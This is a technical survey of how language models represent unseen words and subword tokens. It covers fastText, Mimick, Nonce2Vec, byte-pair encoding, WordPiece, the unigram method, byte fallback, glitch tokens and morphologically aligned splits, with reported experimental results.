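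To see how the network handled new words, Kim and colleagues looked up the listed words with the most similar vectors. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For "loooook" the nearest words were "look", "looks", "looked" and "looking". For "misinformed" they were "informed", "performed", "outperformed" and "transformed", which share its ending and grammatical role but mostly not its meaning. The filters generally did not pick out morphemes, although the researchers had expected them to.

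### The fastText sum

Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, found a simpler way to use spelling. Their method, fastText, extends word2vec, a program that learns a vector for each word by using it to predict the words nearby. In fastText the vectors belong to character n-grams, which are strings of n neighbouring characters. The program marks both edges of a word, shown here as #, and takes all n-grams of three to six characters. For "where", those of length three are #wh, whe, her, ere and re#. The edge marks separate the word "her", which gives #her#, from the "her" inside "where". A listed word also has a vector for the whole word. The word's vector is the sum

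v_w = Σ z_g, over all g in G_w

where G_w is the set of n-grams in word w and z_g is the vector of n-gram g. During training, the program adjusts the n-gram vectors so that v_w has a high dot product with the vectors of words that occur near w and a low one with those of randomly chosen words. "Kindness" and "politeness" both contain "ness#", so sentences with either word help to train that n-gram's vector.

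An unseen word has no whole-word vector, but the rest of the sum still works. Take "slopaganda", for a fastText model trained before anyone coined the word. With its edge marks it has 12 characters, which give 10 n-grams of length three, 9 of length four, 8 of length five and 7 of length six, or 34 in all:

- 22 also occur in "propaganda", from "opa" to "ganda#".
- 6 also occur in "slop", such as "#sl" and "slop".
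- 6 cross the join between the two parts, such as "lopa" and "slopag".

Adding the 34 vectors gives the vector for "slopaganda". If all n-gram vectors had the same length and were at right angles to one another, its cosine would be about 0.64 with "propaganda" and about 0.3 with "slop". Real n-gram vectors differ in length and in the angles between them, so some count for more than others. Bojanowski and colleagues removed n-grams one at a time and found that those that changed a word's vector most were often meaningful parts, such as "fish" in "starfish" and "ness" in "kindness". Every n-gram has a vector because the program assigns each one to one of two million numbered slots, though unrelated n-grams sometimes share a slot.

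Bojanowski and colleagues compared the similarity of the vectors with people's ratings of how similar the words were. They also separated the effect of better vectors for listed words from the effect of having vectors for unseen ones. On one German test, the rank correlation (multiplied by 100) was 61 for word2vec, 64 for fastText with zeros as the vectors for unseen words, and 70 for fastText with vectors for those words added. The three figures were 43, 46 and 47 on a test of rare English words, and fastText did no better than word2vec on common English words.

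Spelling helped with grammar much more than with meaning. In analogy questions, where a program completes "A is to B as C is to D", fastText raised accuracy on Czech grammatical analogies from 53% to 78% but lowered it on German analogies of meaning from 67% to 62%. Researchers still compare much larger models with fastText, for example on invented Italian words.

### Mimick

FastText has to learn its n-gram vectors from a large corpus. Pinter and colleagues wanted to extend embeddings that someone else had already trained, without access to the original text. Their program, Mimick, treats the existing table as a set of worked examples in which the spelling is the question and the embedding is the answer. One recurrent network reads the letters of a word forwards and another reads them backwards. A further layer turns their final states into a predicted vector f(w), and training reduces the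 squared distance between that vector and the real embedding e_w:

loss = ‖f(w) − e_w‖²

Each listed word serves as one example, however often it occurs in text. After training, Mimick can compute a vector for any spelling.

Mimick's vectors reflect a word's grammatical class better than its meaning. The nearest vocabulary words to the misspelling "corssing" were "slicing", "swaying", "pounding" and "grasping", which have the right ending, but "crossing" was not among them. "Lawnmower" was close to "tradesman", "bookmaker" and "postman". Mimick handled names well, placing "Vercellotti" close to "Martinelli" and "Sabatini". On the same rare-word test that Bojanowski and colleagues used, adding Mimick's vectors for missing words raised the original embeddings' score from 8.7 to 27.0. FastText scored 47.3, but its vocabulary was 25 times as large and covered nearly all the test words, so the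 comparison is weak evidence of which method handles unseen words better.

Mimick was most useful for labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, a task that requires grammatical information. With only 5,000 words of labelled training text, it raised accuracy in Hungarian from 82.9% with a single UNK embedding to 88.9%, and in Russian from 87.4% to 89.7%. Accuracy rose by one percentage point in English and fell by about one in Tamil and Vietnamese. With the full training sets, a network that learned from characters while training on the labelling task usually did better than Mimick.

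### Vectors from a few sentences

Spelling is little help with a word like "wug", which has no familiar parts. A reader would work out its meaning from the sentences around it, but word2vec normally needs many of these. Herbelot and Baroni (2017), in *High-risk learning*, tested whether one sentence could be enough. They took 300 words that each had a Wikipedia article and replaced each word's vector with random numbers. Word2vec then learned a new vector from the article's first sentence, which for "insulin" says that it is a peptide hormone produced by beta cells in the pancreas. They ranked all 259,376 words in the vocabulary by closeness to the new vector and noted the rank of the original one. With word2vec's usual settings, the median rank was 111,012, not far from a random guess.

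Simply adding up the vectors of the other words in the definition, leaving out words such as "the" and "of", brought the median rank to 861. Herbelot and Baroni's own method, Nonce2Vec, starts from a similar sum and then trains it further. It takes much larger steps than word2vec, with a learning rate of 1 instead of 0.025, and looks at 15 words on each side instead of 5. To protect what the model has already learned, it changes only the new word's vector. The learning rate then shrinks as the word recurs:

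α = α₀ × e^(−t/70)

where α₀ is the initial rate and t counts the training steps involving the new word. After 70 steps the rate is down to 37% of its starting value. Nonce2Vec reached a median rank of 623.

Nonce2Vec lost its advantage on ordinary sentences. In a second test, each invented word stood for a mixture of two real things. "Valtuor", for example, combined cucumber and celery, and its example sentences were real sentences about either vegetable with "valtuor" put in place of the vegetable's name. Herbelot and Baroni compared the vectors with people's ratings of how similar each invented word was to other words. Nonce2Vec did no better overall than adding up the vectors of the context words. They suggested that random sentences often reveal little about a word, and that Nonce2Vec's large early steps are harmful if the first sentence is uninformative. *An Attention-Based Model for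 Predicting Contextual Informativeness and Curriculum Learning Applications* (2022) found Nonce2Vec much more sensitive to its settings than word2vec or fastText.

Khodak, Saunshi and colleagues (2018), in *A La Carte Embedding*, kept the sum but corrected a fault in it. All word vectors have large components in a few shared directions, and adding many vectors together magnifies these at the expense of the directions that distinguish one word from another. Leaving out words like "the" does not solve this, because content words have such components too. Khodak and colleagues therefore learned a correction from words whose vectors were already good. For each known word w, they computed u_w, the average over its contexts of the summed context vectors. They then used linear regression to find the single matrix A that best satisfied

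v_w ≈ A × u_w

for all known words at once. For a new word, the program averages its contexts in the same way and multiplies by A.

The matrix can make words easier to tell apart by shrinking a number that is large in every word's vector. Suppose, as an invented example, that the context averages of two new words are (5, 1) and (5, −1), and that every word in the language has a large first number. The cosine between the two is 0.92, so they look like near-synonyms. A matrix that divides the first number by ten gives (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), and the cosine falls to −0.6.

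Khodak and colleagues ran both of Herbelot and Baroni's tests. In the table, a lower rank is better. The last three columns give the correlation with people's ratings after two, four and six sentences.

| Method | Median rank from a definition | Two | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, usual settings | 111,012 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sum of context, without function words | 861 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
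| Nonce2Vec | 623 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| À la carte | 165.5 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

The matrix greatly improved the results on definitions but only slightly improved those on ordinary sentences. With six sentences, the plain sum still gave the best results.

The definition test also has a weakness, because the supposedly new word had already influenced the vectors used to reconstruct it. "Insulin", for example, was in the text from which word2vec learned the vectors for "hormone" and "pancreas". Khodak and colleagues built a stricter test by removing every sentence containing any of 455 rare words from a Wikipedia corpus before training. They then gave the program between 1 and 128 of the removed sentences for each word. À la carte beat the other ways of combining context vectors, but its correlation was below the 0.45 that word2vec reached when trained from scratch on text that included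 up to 255 sentences for each word.

### Reading a new word and writing one

All these methods give a model a better input than UNK for a new word. To read the word, the model only needs a vector computed from its spelling or context. Generating the word is harder because the model's probabilities must sum to 1, so it has to reserve some probability for words outside its vocabulary and divide that among an unlimited number of possible strings.

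Kim and colleagues' network could read words missing from its vocabulary but could not produce them. Its input layer accepted any string of letters, so it could place "loooook" near "look", but its output layer divided all the probability among the listed words. FastText and Mimick are not language models, and supplying their vectors to a closed-vocabulary model changes only what the model can read. Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction in *Between words and characters*, where they describe fastText as open-vocabulary for input but not for generation.

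A model that generates one character at a time has no such limit. It computes the probability of "wug" by multiplying the probabilities of w, u, g and the end of the word, just as other models do with the tokens of a multi-token word. Every string gets some probability, and the probabilities still sum to 1. But the model has to spell out even "the" every time, so a sentence becomes a much longer sequence, which makes connections between distant words harder to learn. In the 2010s, character-level models usually predicted text less well than word-level models, although byte-level models later revived the approach.

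Mielke and Eisner (2018), in *Spell Once, Summon Anywhere*, combined the two levels. A word-level network predicts the next word from a list that includes UNK. When it chooses UNK, a second, smaller network spells out a new word letter by letter. The probability of a new word is therefore

p(word) = p(UNK, given the context) × p(spelling, given h)

where h is the word-level network's internal state at that point. The spelling network learns to spell listed words from their embeddings, so it needs something like an embedding for the new word too. The word-level network favours words whose embeddings have a high dot product with h. Among vectors no longer than h, the one with the highest dot product is h itself, so Mielke and Eisner used h in place of the missing embedding. If the context calls for a past-tense verb, h resembles the embeddings of such verbs, and the spelling network tends to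 produce something ending in "-ed".

The spelling network learns the spelling of each listed word only once, however often the word occurs in text. In the Penn Treebank, "th" is the most common pair of letters in running text but only the 156th most common when each distinct word counts once. New words resemble the many words on the list more than they resemble "the" and "that". When Mielke and Eisner gave the trained network the embedding of "grounded", it produced "stipped", and for "Clive" it produced "Dickey".

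They tested the model on WikiText-2 with the original words restored in place of UNK. The table shows bits per character, where lower is better. A score of 4 bits means that the model gave each character an average probability of one in sixteen.

| Model | Words never seen in training | Words seen 1–99 times | Words seen 100 times or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters only | 3.89 | 2.08 | 1.38 |
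| Two levels | 4.00 | 1.64 | 1.10 |
| Two levels, speller ignores context | 4.13 | 1.65 | 1.10 |

Context helped with new words, saving 0.13 bits per character, which makes a ten-letter word about two and a half times as probable. But the model that used only characters did even better on new words, and the two-level model's overall lead came from words it had seen in training. Mielke and Eisner suggested that their spelling network may have been too small.

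The two-level model also cannot read the new words it writes, which is the opposite of the gap in Kim and colleagues' network. After spelling out a new word, it passes the embedding of UNK back to the word-level network, so if the word comes up again, the model has to spell it from scratch. This hurts its predictions, because new words tend to recur within an article. *Learning to Create and Reuse Words in Open-Vocabulary Neural Language Modeling* (Kawakami, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) had dealt with this problem by adding a cache of recent words from which its character-based model could copy. In Mielke and Eisner's comparison on WikiText-2, the cache lowered that model's score from 1.67 to 1.50 bits per character. The two-level model scored 1.46 without a cache.

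Languages with many word forms remained harder to model even with an open vocabulary. Cotterell and colleagues trained character-level networks on speeches from the European Parliament in 21 languages, with the same content in each. They divided the bits needed for each passage by the length of its English version, so that spelling conventions would not affect the result (the sound spelled "č" in Czech is spelled "tsch" in German). Text was generally harder to predict in languages with more inflectional categories (rank correlation 0.59). When they replaced every word with its dictionary form, the correlation vanished. Finnish went from harder than English, at 1.05 bits against 0.85, to slightly easier, at 0.79 against 0.83. The experiment could not show whether the endings carry extra information that no model could predict, or whether these networks failed to learn patterns that were there.

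On Wikipedia articles in seven languages, Mielke and Eisner's model, which they had not tuned for these languages, did no better than a much simpler model they had included only as a baseline. The baseline used byte-pair encoding, which splits rare words into frequent pieces, and its advantage was clearest in Finnish, Russian and Czech. Mielke and Eisner were surprised that, as far as they knew, nobody had tried such a simple method as an open-vocabulary language model before.

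## Splitting words into subword tokens, from 2016

Byte-pair encoding (BPE), the baseline that matched or beat Mielke and Eisner's own model on Wikipedia text, began as a way to compress files. In 1994 Philip Gage published a program that repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring bytes in a file and replaces every occurrence with a single byte that the file does not contain. Mielke and colleagues trace equivalent procedures back to 1975, when one was used to find patterns in natural language.

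Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted the method to translation. Their paper appeared at a conference in 2016, and most language models have since used some form of the method. They observed that a good translator can translate many unfamiliar words from their parts. In a sample of 100 rare words from their German training data, they counted 56 compounds, 21 names, 6 loanwords that resemble their English counterparts and 5 words with a transparent affix, such as "süßlich" ("sweetish"). A network that received the parts of such words might learn to translate them in the same way.

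### Learning merges from a toy corpus

Unlike Gage's program, which merges bytes, the program by Sennrich and colleagues merges characters. It adds each merged pair to the vocabulary as a new token and never merges across a word boundary. It starts by splitting every word into characters and adding a mark for the end of the word, shown here as #. It then counts all neighbouring pairs, merges the most frequent one everywhere, and repeats. The researcher decides only how many merges to make.

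"Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units" includes a program that learns merges from a sample corpus of four words: "low" 5 times, "lower" twice, "newest" 6 times and "widest" 3 times. The first five merges join "e" with "s", "es" with "t", "est" with the end-of-word marker, "l" with "o", and "lo" with "w".

| Merge | Pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
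| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + # | 9 | est# |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |

The pair e + s occurs 9 times, 6 in "newest" and 3 in "widest". The pairs s + t and t + # also start at 9, and the program merges whichever tied pair it encountered first. The pair w + e starts at 8, but its count drops to 2 after the first merge because the second e of "newest" is now part of "es". After five merges, the vocabulary has 16 tokens: ten letters, the end mark and the five merged strings.

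To split a new word, the program cuts it into letters and applies the merges in the same order. "Lowest" never occurred in the corpus, but it becomes low + est#, and those pieces occur 7 and 9 times. A model trained on this text would have an embedding for each half. "Lower" did occur in the corpus, but only twice, which was too few for it to become a single token, so it stays split as low + e + r + #.

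The same five merges split "slowest" into s + low + est#, although "slow" and "low" are unrelated in meaning. They split "nest" into n + est#, giving it the same final token as "newest", although the "est" in "nest" is not a superlative ending.

On real text, BPE kept the vocabulary small and the text short. The German side of the training data had about 100 million words, 1.75 million of them distinct. Splitting it into single characters produced 550 million tokens. BPE produced 112 million tokens, only 63,000 of them distinct, and left no unknown tokens in a separate test text. Morfessor, a program that looks for morphemes, produced a text of similar length but needed 544,000 distinct tokens and still left 237 unknown tokens in the test text.

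### Results on rare and unseen words

Sennrich and colleagues compared BPE with two networks that used whole words. One wrote UNK for any word outside its list of 500,000, and the other replaced each UNK using a dictionary, much as Luong and colleagues had done. The table gives F1 scores from 0 to 100, which combine precision (the share of the system's words that were in the human translation) with recall (the share of the human translation's words that the system wrote). "Rare" words are outside the 50,000 most frequent in the training data, and "unseen" words did not occur there.

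| System | German, rare | German, unseen | Russian, rare | Russian, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words, UNK | 20.4 | 0.0 | 25.2 | 0.0 |
| Whole words, dictionary | 36.8 | 36.8 | 26.5 | 6.6 |
| BPE, separate merges for each language | 40.9 | 29.3 | 29.7 | 15.6 |
| BPE, shared merges | 41.8 | 33.6 | 29.7 | 18.3 |

BPE improved the translation of rare words into both languages. For unseen words, it nearly tripled the dictionary system's score in Russian but scored lower than that system in German. Many of the unseen German words were names, and the dictionary system copied any word it could not look up. Copying works between English and German but fails in Russian, which uses a different alphabet. In German, the network with shared merges produced slightly more of the right unseen words than the dictionary system (a recall of 29.8% against 26.5%), but also many more wrong ones (a precision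 of 38.6% against 60.6%).

Some of the wrong words were plausible inventions. The BPE network translated "asinine situation" as "Asinin-Situation", as if German had borrowed the English adjective, where the human translator wrote "dumme Situation". Other errors came from splitting the same name differently in the two languages. With merges learned separately for each language, the network spelled the Norwegian dish "rakfisk" in Russian with an extra p at the front. Sennrich and colleagues traced this to training pairs such as "prakriti", in which the English piece "rak" lined up with the Russian piece "pra". Learning one list of merges from both languages together made such mismatches rarer.

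A bad split did not always spoil the translation. One BPE network correctly translated "health research institutes" as "Gesundheitsforschungsinstituten", although it built the word from the pieces Gesundheits + forsch + ungsinstitu + ten, which break both "Forschung" ("research") and "Instituten" in the middle.

Splitting also helped with words that the training data did contain. Sennrich and colleagues trained two networks that differed only in whether they kept 50,000 or 500,000 German words whole. The 500,000th most common word had occurred only twice. In the network that kept 500,000 words whole, accuracy fell steeply as whole words became rarer, then recovered beyond the 500,000th word, where the network began to split words into pairs of letters. It was less accurate on words it had seen twice as single tokens than on even rarer words that it split, because the letter pairs had occurred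 in many other words.

*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compared a neural system with an older statistical one of similar quality, translating from German to English. The neural system did better on very infrequent words, contrary to what most researchers believed at the time. It also left about 3,800 of 64,000 words untranslated, compared with 2,300 for the statistical system. The two systems differed in much more than their tokens, so this comparison doesn't show that subwords caused the advantage.

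### WordPiece and the unigram method

Engineers at Google had described a similar method, WordPiece, in 2012 for Japanese and Korean voice search. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) used it with vocabularies of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. In the paper's example sentence, "Jet makers feud over seat width with big orders at stake", WordPiece split only "Jet" (J + et) and "feud" (fe + ud).

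WordPiece differs from BPE in how it chooses merges and how it splits words. BPE merges the most frequent pair, while WordPiece merges the pair that most raises the probability of the training text under a simple language model built from the tokens. Two very common letters often appear side by side by chance, so merging them raises that probability less than merging two letters that rarely occur apart. To split a word, BPE replays its merges in order, while WordPiece takes the longest token that matches the start of the word, then repeats this on what remains. In the toy corpus, a sixth merge would add the token "ne". BPE would still split "nest" into n + est#, because the merges that build "est#" come first, but longest-match splitting would give ne + s + t + #.

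Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, proposed a method that gives every possible split a probability. It assumes that tokens occur independently of one another, so the probability of a split is the product of the probabilities of its pieces:

P(split) = p(piece 1) × p(piece 2) × … × p(piece M)

The tokenizer then chooses the split whose token probabilities have the highest product. Suppose it is splitting "lowest", and "low" has a probability of 0.01, "est" 0.02, "lo" 0.004 and "west" 0.005. Then low + est scores 0.0002 and lo + west scores 0.00002, so the tokenizer chooses low + est. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best split without listing them all. This is called the unigram method because the model treats each token as independent of the others.

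BPE builds its vocabulary up from letters, whereas the unigram method starts with far too many tokens and removes most of them:

1. Collect a large starting set, such as all single characters and the most frequent strings in the corpus.
2. Estimate each token's probability from the corpus, counting every possible split of the text in proportion to its probability.
3. Calculate how much the probability of the corpus would fall without each token.
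4. Keep the most useful tokens, for example the top 80%, along with all single characters, and return to step 2 until the vocabulary is small enough.

BPE and the unigram method gave almost equal translations when each sentence was always split the same way. The benefit of the unigram method came from training on varied splits. Kudo sampled a new split each time a sentence came up in training, favouring the more probable ones, so "Hello" might be a single token in one round and H + ello or He + llo in others. This raised BLEU by one to two points for most language pairs, and by more on kinds of text that the training data lacked. For German-to-English translation, sampled splits improved on BPE by 1.4 points on news and 9.9 points on patents.

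### Bytes as a last resort

Subwords remove the need for UNK only if the vocabulary contains every character. Google's translation system kept about 500 characters for Western languages and more for Asian ones, and replaced all others with an unknown symbol. If a vocabulary lacks a language's script, UNK can replace most of a text. *UNKs Everywhere* (2020) reports that multilingual BERT, a Google model for about a hundred languages, received text in Amharic, Tibetan and Khmer mostly as UNK. *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (2022) found that for many languages not written in the Latin script, over 10% of the tokens given to the English models BERT and T5 were UNK. *Since the Scientific Literature Is Multilingual, Our Models Should Be Too* (2024) tested an English-only vocabulary on scientific abstracts and found that over 60%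 of the tokens were UNK in Chinese, Korean, Japanese, Arabic and Hindi. A model given such an abstract has to rely on the numbers and Latin-script names left in it.

A vocabulary that includes a token for each of the 256 possible bytes can represent any string, because the UTF-8 standard writes every character as one to four bytes. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, starts with bytes and uses BPE to merge frequent sequences into letters and then into words. Other tokenizers merge characters and use bytes only for characters that have no token, a method called byte fallback. *Training and Evaluation of a Multilingual Tokenizer for GPT-SW3* (2023) describes a tokenizer that has a character set covering 99.99% of its training text and encodes the rarest characters as bytes.

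The Hindi letter न ("na") takes up three bytes. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) explains that a byte-level tokenizer trained on too little Hindi to merge those bytes uses three tokens for every such letter. How often characters are split this way depends on the tokenizer. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran three current tokenizers on the same public texts and counted the tokens that were single bytes of a split character. The table shows their share of all tokens.

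| Language | Qwen3.8 | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | MiniCPM5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.003% | 0.004% | 0.03% |
| Chinese (web) | 0.44% | 0.79% | 2.2% |
| Hebrew | 0.22% | 12% | 44% |
| Armenian | 9.8% | 82% | 91% |
| Amharic | 45% | 88% | 89% |

In Chinese, most of the split characters were rare ones such as 冢 ("burial mound"). In Amharic, all three tokenizers split most characters into bytes.

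Byte fallback lets a tokenizer encode any new word, name or typo in full, but it does not ensure that the resulting tokens are informative. *Efficiency Measured in English* (2026) points out that a tokenizer with byte fallback cannot produce UNK, so the usual check for problems, the share of UNK tokens, is always zero. The tokenizer of TinyLlama, a small model, produced no UNK tokens on Odia, a language of eastern India, yet 93.6% of the tokens carried no lexical content. Multilingual BERT also failed on Odia, but its UNK tokens made the failure visible.

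The byte tokens themselves get plenty of training. Zhang and colleagues estimated that if Qwen3.8 had as much training text as its predecessor Qwen3, the median byte token used for split characters would have occurred about 700 million times. But those occurrences are spread over many unrelated characters, so a byte's embedding can hold little information about any one of them. A milder form of the problem affects English words that split into meaningless letter groups, as "nest" does in the toy corpus. Since 2020, researchers have tested how much such splits harm a model.

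### One word, many splits

A tokenizer always gives the same split for the same word, but the vocabulary usually allows many others. Mielke and Eisner give the example of "exoskeleton", which a BPE tokenizer splits into ex + os + kel + eton. A language model that writes text token by token could produce the same word from smaller pieces, or one letter at a time. If every string of letters were a token, an 11-letter word would have 2^10, or 1,024, splits. The full probability of a word is the sum over all of them:

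P(word) = Σ P(split), over all splits that spell the word

The usual score includes only the probability of the tokenizer's own split. In the invented example for "lowest", the probabilities of the two splits sum to 0.00022, and the more probable one accounts for 91% of that. *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (2021) argues that evaluations should use the sum, because it measures the model's ability without restricting it to one tokenizer's choices.

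Under the unigram method the sum is easy to calculate because the pieces are independent, and *What Language is This?* (2026) defines a string's probability in this way. In a neural language model each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it, so the terms share no simple structure. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proved that calculating the exact sum is #P-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Researchers therefore estimate it by importance sampling. They draw K splits at random from a distribution q that is easy to sample from, and compute

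P(word) ≈ (1/K) × Σ P(split) / q(split)

Dividing by q corrects for the fact that the sampling draws some splits more often than others.

*Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) applied such estimates to a range of models and texts. In most cases the sum changed the log-likelihood by no more than 0.5%. A change of 0.5% would make a word with a log-probability of −20 about 10% more probable. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* also found that its estimates settled close to the probability of the standard split, though nobody can check them against the true sum for long strings because it can't be calculated.

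Ordinary scores are therefore accurate enough for most text. But Chirkova and colleagues found a larger gap in text with long, complex words, and tests of new words often use words like these. If two invented forms have nearly equal scores, which one ranks higher could depend on the splits the calculation left out.

### Tokens that training left behind

A token can also be in the vocabulary and still be almost new to the model. In the toy corpus, every "es" and "est" ended up inside "est#", and every "lo" inside "low", so those three tokens remain in the vocabulary but no longer occur in the corpus. A model trained on it would never adjust its embedding for "lo", but would need that embedding for the new word "lost", which splits into lo + s + t + #. Sennrich and colleagues noticed the same effect in their own data, where every "safeguar" had merged into "safeguard". They suggested undoing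 merges until all the pieces are known, but never needed to do so for their test text.

Glitch tokens are tokens that make a model behave oddly because it had little or no training on them. The best-known is " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space, from the GPT-2 tokenizer. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, explain that developers usually train the tokenizer separately, on a smaller body of text than the model's, so a string that is common in the tokenizer's text may hardly occur in the model's. Several of GPT-2's glitch tokens are usernames or parts of them, such as " TheNitrome" from "TheNitromeFan". Land and Bartolo also traced several long tokens in the tokenizer of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, to a single document in the tokenizer's published training data. That document tested the maximum length of variable names in Java.

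Their detection method has three steps. They first set aside tokens that are incomplete characters and tokens that the tokenizer never produces from text. They then rank the rest using the model's weights. Many models have separate tables of embeddings for reading and for writing tokens. In the reading table, the training text changes a token's vector only when the token occurs. Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, so the vector of a token that never occurs shrinks towards zero. A very short vector therefore suggests that the model rarely or never saw the token in training.

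Where one table serves both purposes, they use a different measure. At each training step, the model learns to give a lower score to every token that did not come next. Tokens that never come next receive only this kind of adjustment, so their vectors drift in a common direction. Land and Bartolo average the vectors of tokens known to be unused, such as reserved placeholders, to get a reference vector u. They then calculate each token's distance from it:

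distance = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ × ‖u‖)

where e is the token's vector. A distance near 0 means that the token's vector points the same way as those of the unused tokens.

In the last step, they take the 2% of tokens that look most suspicious and give the model repetitive prompts that would lead it to repeat almost any normal token. They count a token as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% in every prompt. They also ran this check on the whole vocabulary of OLMo v1.7, an open model. It confirmed 191 tokens, 175 of which were in the top 2%, so the ranking misses few. The rankings also closely followed how often each token had occurred in OLMo's training data.

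Land and Bartolo found such tokens in every model they tested, typically 0.1–1% of the vocabulary.

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 | 0.02% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 | 0.3% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.4% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.2% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.6% |

GPT-NeoX and GPT-J were both trained on the Pile and have vocabularies of nearly the same size. GPT-NeoX's tokenizer was also trained on the Pile, but GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer. GPT-J has twenty times as many confirmed under-trained tokens, which supports Land and Bartolo's view that a mismatch between the tokenizer's training text and the model's is a main cause of such tokens.

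The choice of tokens also affects how many glitch tokens a model has. *MUTANT* (2025) compared two tokenizers for Indian languages that shared 90% of their vocabulary. One filled the last 10% with more subwords, and the other filled it with sequences of several words. Models trained with the second had far fewer glitch tokens, apparently because the last subwords that BPE adds are rare. Not every strange-looking token is a glitch token, though. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) found groups of objectionable tokens in Qwen2.5-1.5B that seem to have strongly affected the weights because they were so common in training.

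Language models still had glitch tokens in 2026. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. They called a token a glitch if the model failed any of the three tasks. By this definition, 11.9% of Qwen3.8-27B's tokens were glitches, as were 13.2% of GLM-4.7-Flash's and 13.8% of Gemma 4 31B's. If only failures to repeat the token are counted, the figures fall to 6.8%, 7.9% and 8.3%.

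These rates do not show that the problem has grown since 2024. Tang and colleagues counted any inexact copy as a failure, whereas Land and Bartolo counted a token only if its probability was below 1% under prompts designed to make repetition easy. The test by Tang and colleagues also partly measures general ability, since Llama 3.1 8B failed on 22,026 tokens and Llama 3.1 70B on 15,878, although the two share a vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues used a stricter criterion, looking for byte tokens in four recent models that had received no training at all. They found exactly 13 still at their starting values, all for byte values that cannot occur in valid UTF-8 text.

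Less is known about closed models. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many of their tokenizer's glitch tokens, and that GPT-4o's new tokenizer had others, some apparently from Chinese advertisements. For GPT-5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6, Tang and colleagues cite only forum posts and a user's bug report, which don't show how often the problem occurs.

Models can often interpret a glitch token's string correctly once it is split differently. One of the models that Tang and colleagues tested correctly described "fort awesome" as an icon library, but took "fortawesome", a single glitch token, for a game about building forts. Removing the merge that creates a glitch token can break other tokens that are built from it. Without "rastructure", for example, the Qwen3.8 tokenizer can no longer build the normal token "Infrastructure". Tang and colleagues therefore left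 the tokenizer unchanged and replaced each glitch token with whichever split into normal tokens worked best in trials. This repaired 85% of glitch tokens on average. It also raised accuracy from 45% to 68% when they tested five of the models on questions, copying and code completion with glitch tokens in the text.

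## Whether the pieces must match meaningful parts, from 2020

A subword tokenizer may cut a word between its meaningful parts or through the middle of one. The tokenizer of ALBERT, a small Google model, splits "clerking" into clerk + ing, which is a morphological split. A GPT tokenizer splits it into cler + king, which is an alien split because neither piece is related to the word's meaning.

In 2020 Kaj Bostrom and Greg Durrett trained the same kind of model with different tokenizers and found that tokens closer to morphemes gave better results on several tasks. But the tokenizers also had different vocabularies, so the splits may not have caused the improvement. Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2021), in *Superbizarre Is Not Superb*, kept the vocabulary fixed and changed only how words were split into tokens from it.

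### The same words, split two ways

Their model was BERT, from 2018. Its WordPiece tokenizer takes the longest matching piece first, so the first piece it takes from "superbizarre" is "superb", a word of praise.

Hofmann and colleagues argued that a model can either store a complex word's meaning or compute it from the word's pieces. BERT splits "mobilize" into mob + ili + ze, but the word occurs 6,904 times in the English Wikipedia, BERT's main training text, so BERT can store its meaning in its weights despite the odd pieces. "Templatize", which BERT splits into te + mp + lat + ize, does not occur there at all, so BERT has to compute its meaning from the pieces, and three of the four are meaningless. If this account is right, bad splits should cause the most trouble with rare and new words.

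To test it, they collected words with prefixes or suffixes from three sources and classed each word by where it mostly appeared: positive or negative Amazon reviews, physics or computer science papers, and entertainment or discussion groups on Reddit. The model had to predict each word's class from the word alone. One version used BERT's ordinary splits. Another, DelBERT, split the same words into stems and affixes, using only tokens already in BERT's vocabulary and putting a hyphen after each prefix. Two further versions hid part of each word, one the affixes and the other the stem. The table gives F1 scores on test words, from 0 to 100, averaged over 20 training runs.

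| Version | Reviews | Papers | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary splits | 62.4 | 70.0 | 66.4 |
| DelBERT, stems and affixes | 63.9 | 72.3 | 70.1 |
| Stem only | 57.3 | 69.7 | 68.4 |
| Affixes only | 53.9 | 60.3 | 59.6 |

DelBERT gained a modest 1.5 to 3.7 points on a task where even people, given 100 words from each source, were right only 71% to 78% of the time. As predicted, it was ahead on words with up to 500 occurrences but not on more frequent ones, where ordinary BERT did about as well, or better in the case of the review words.

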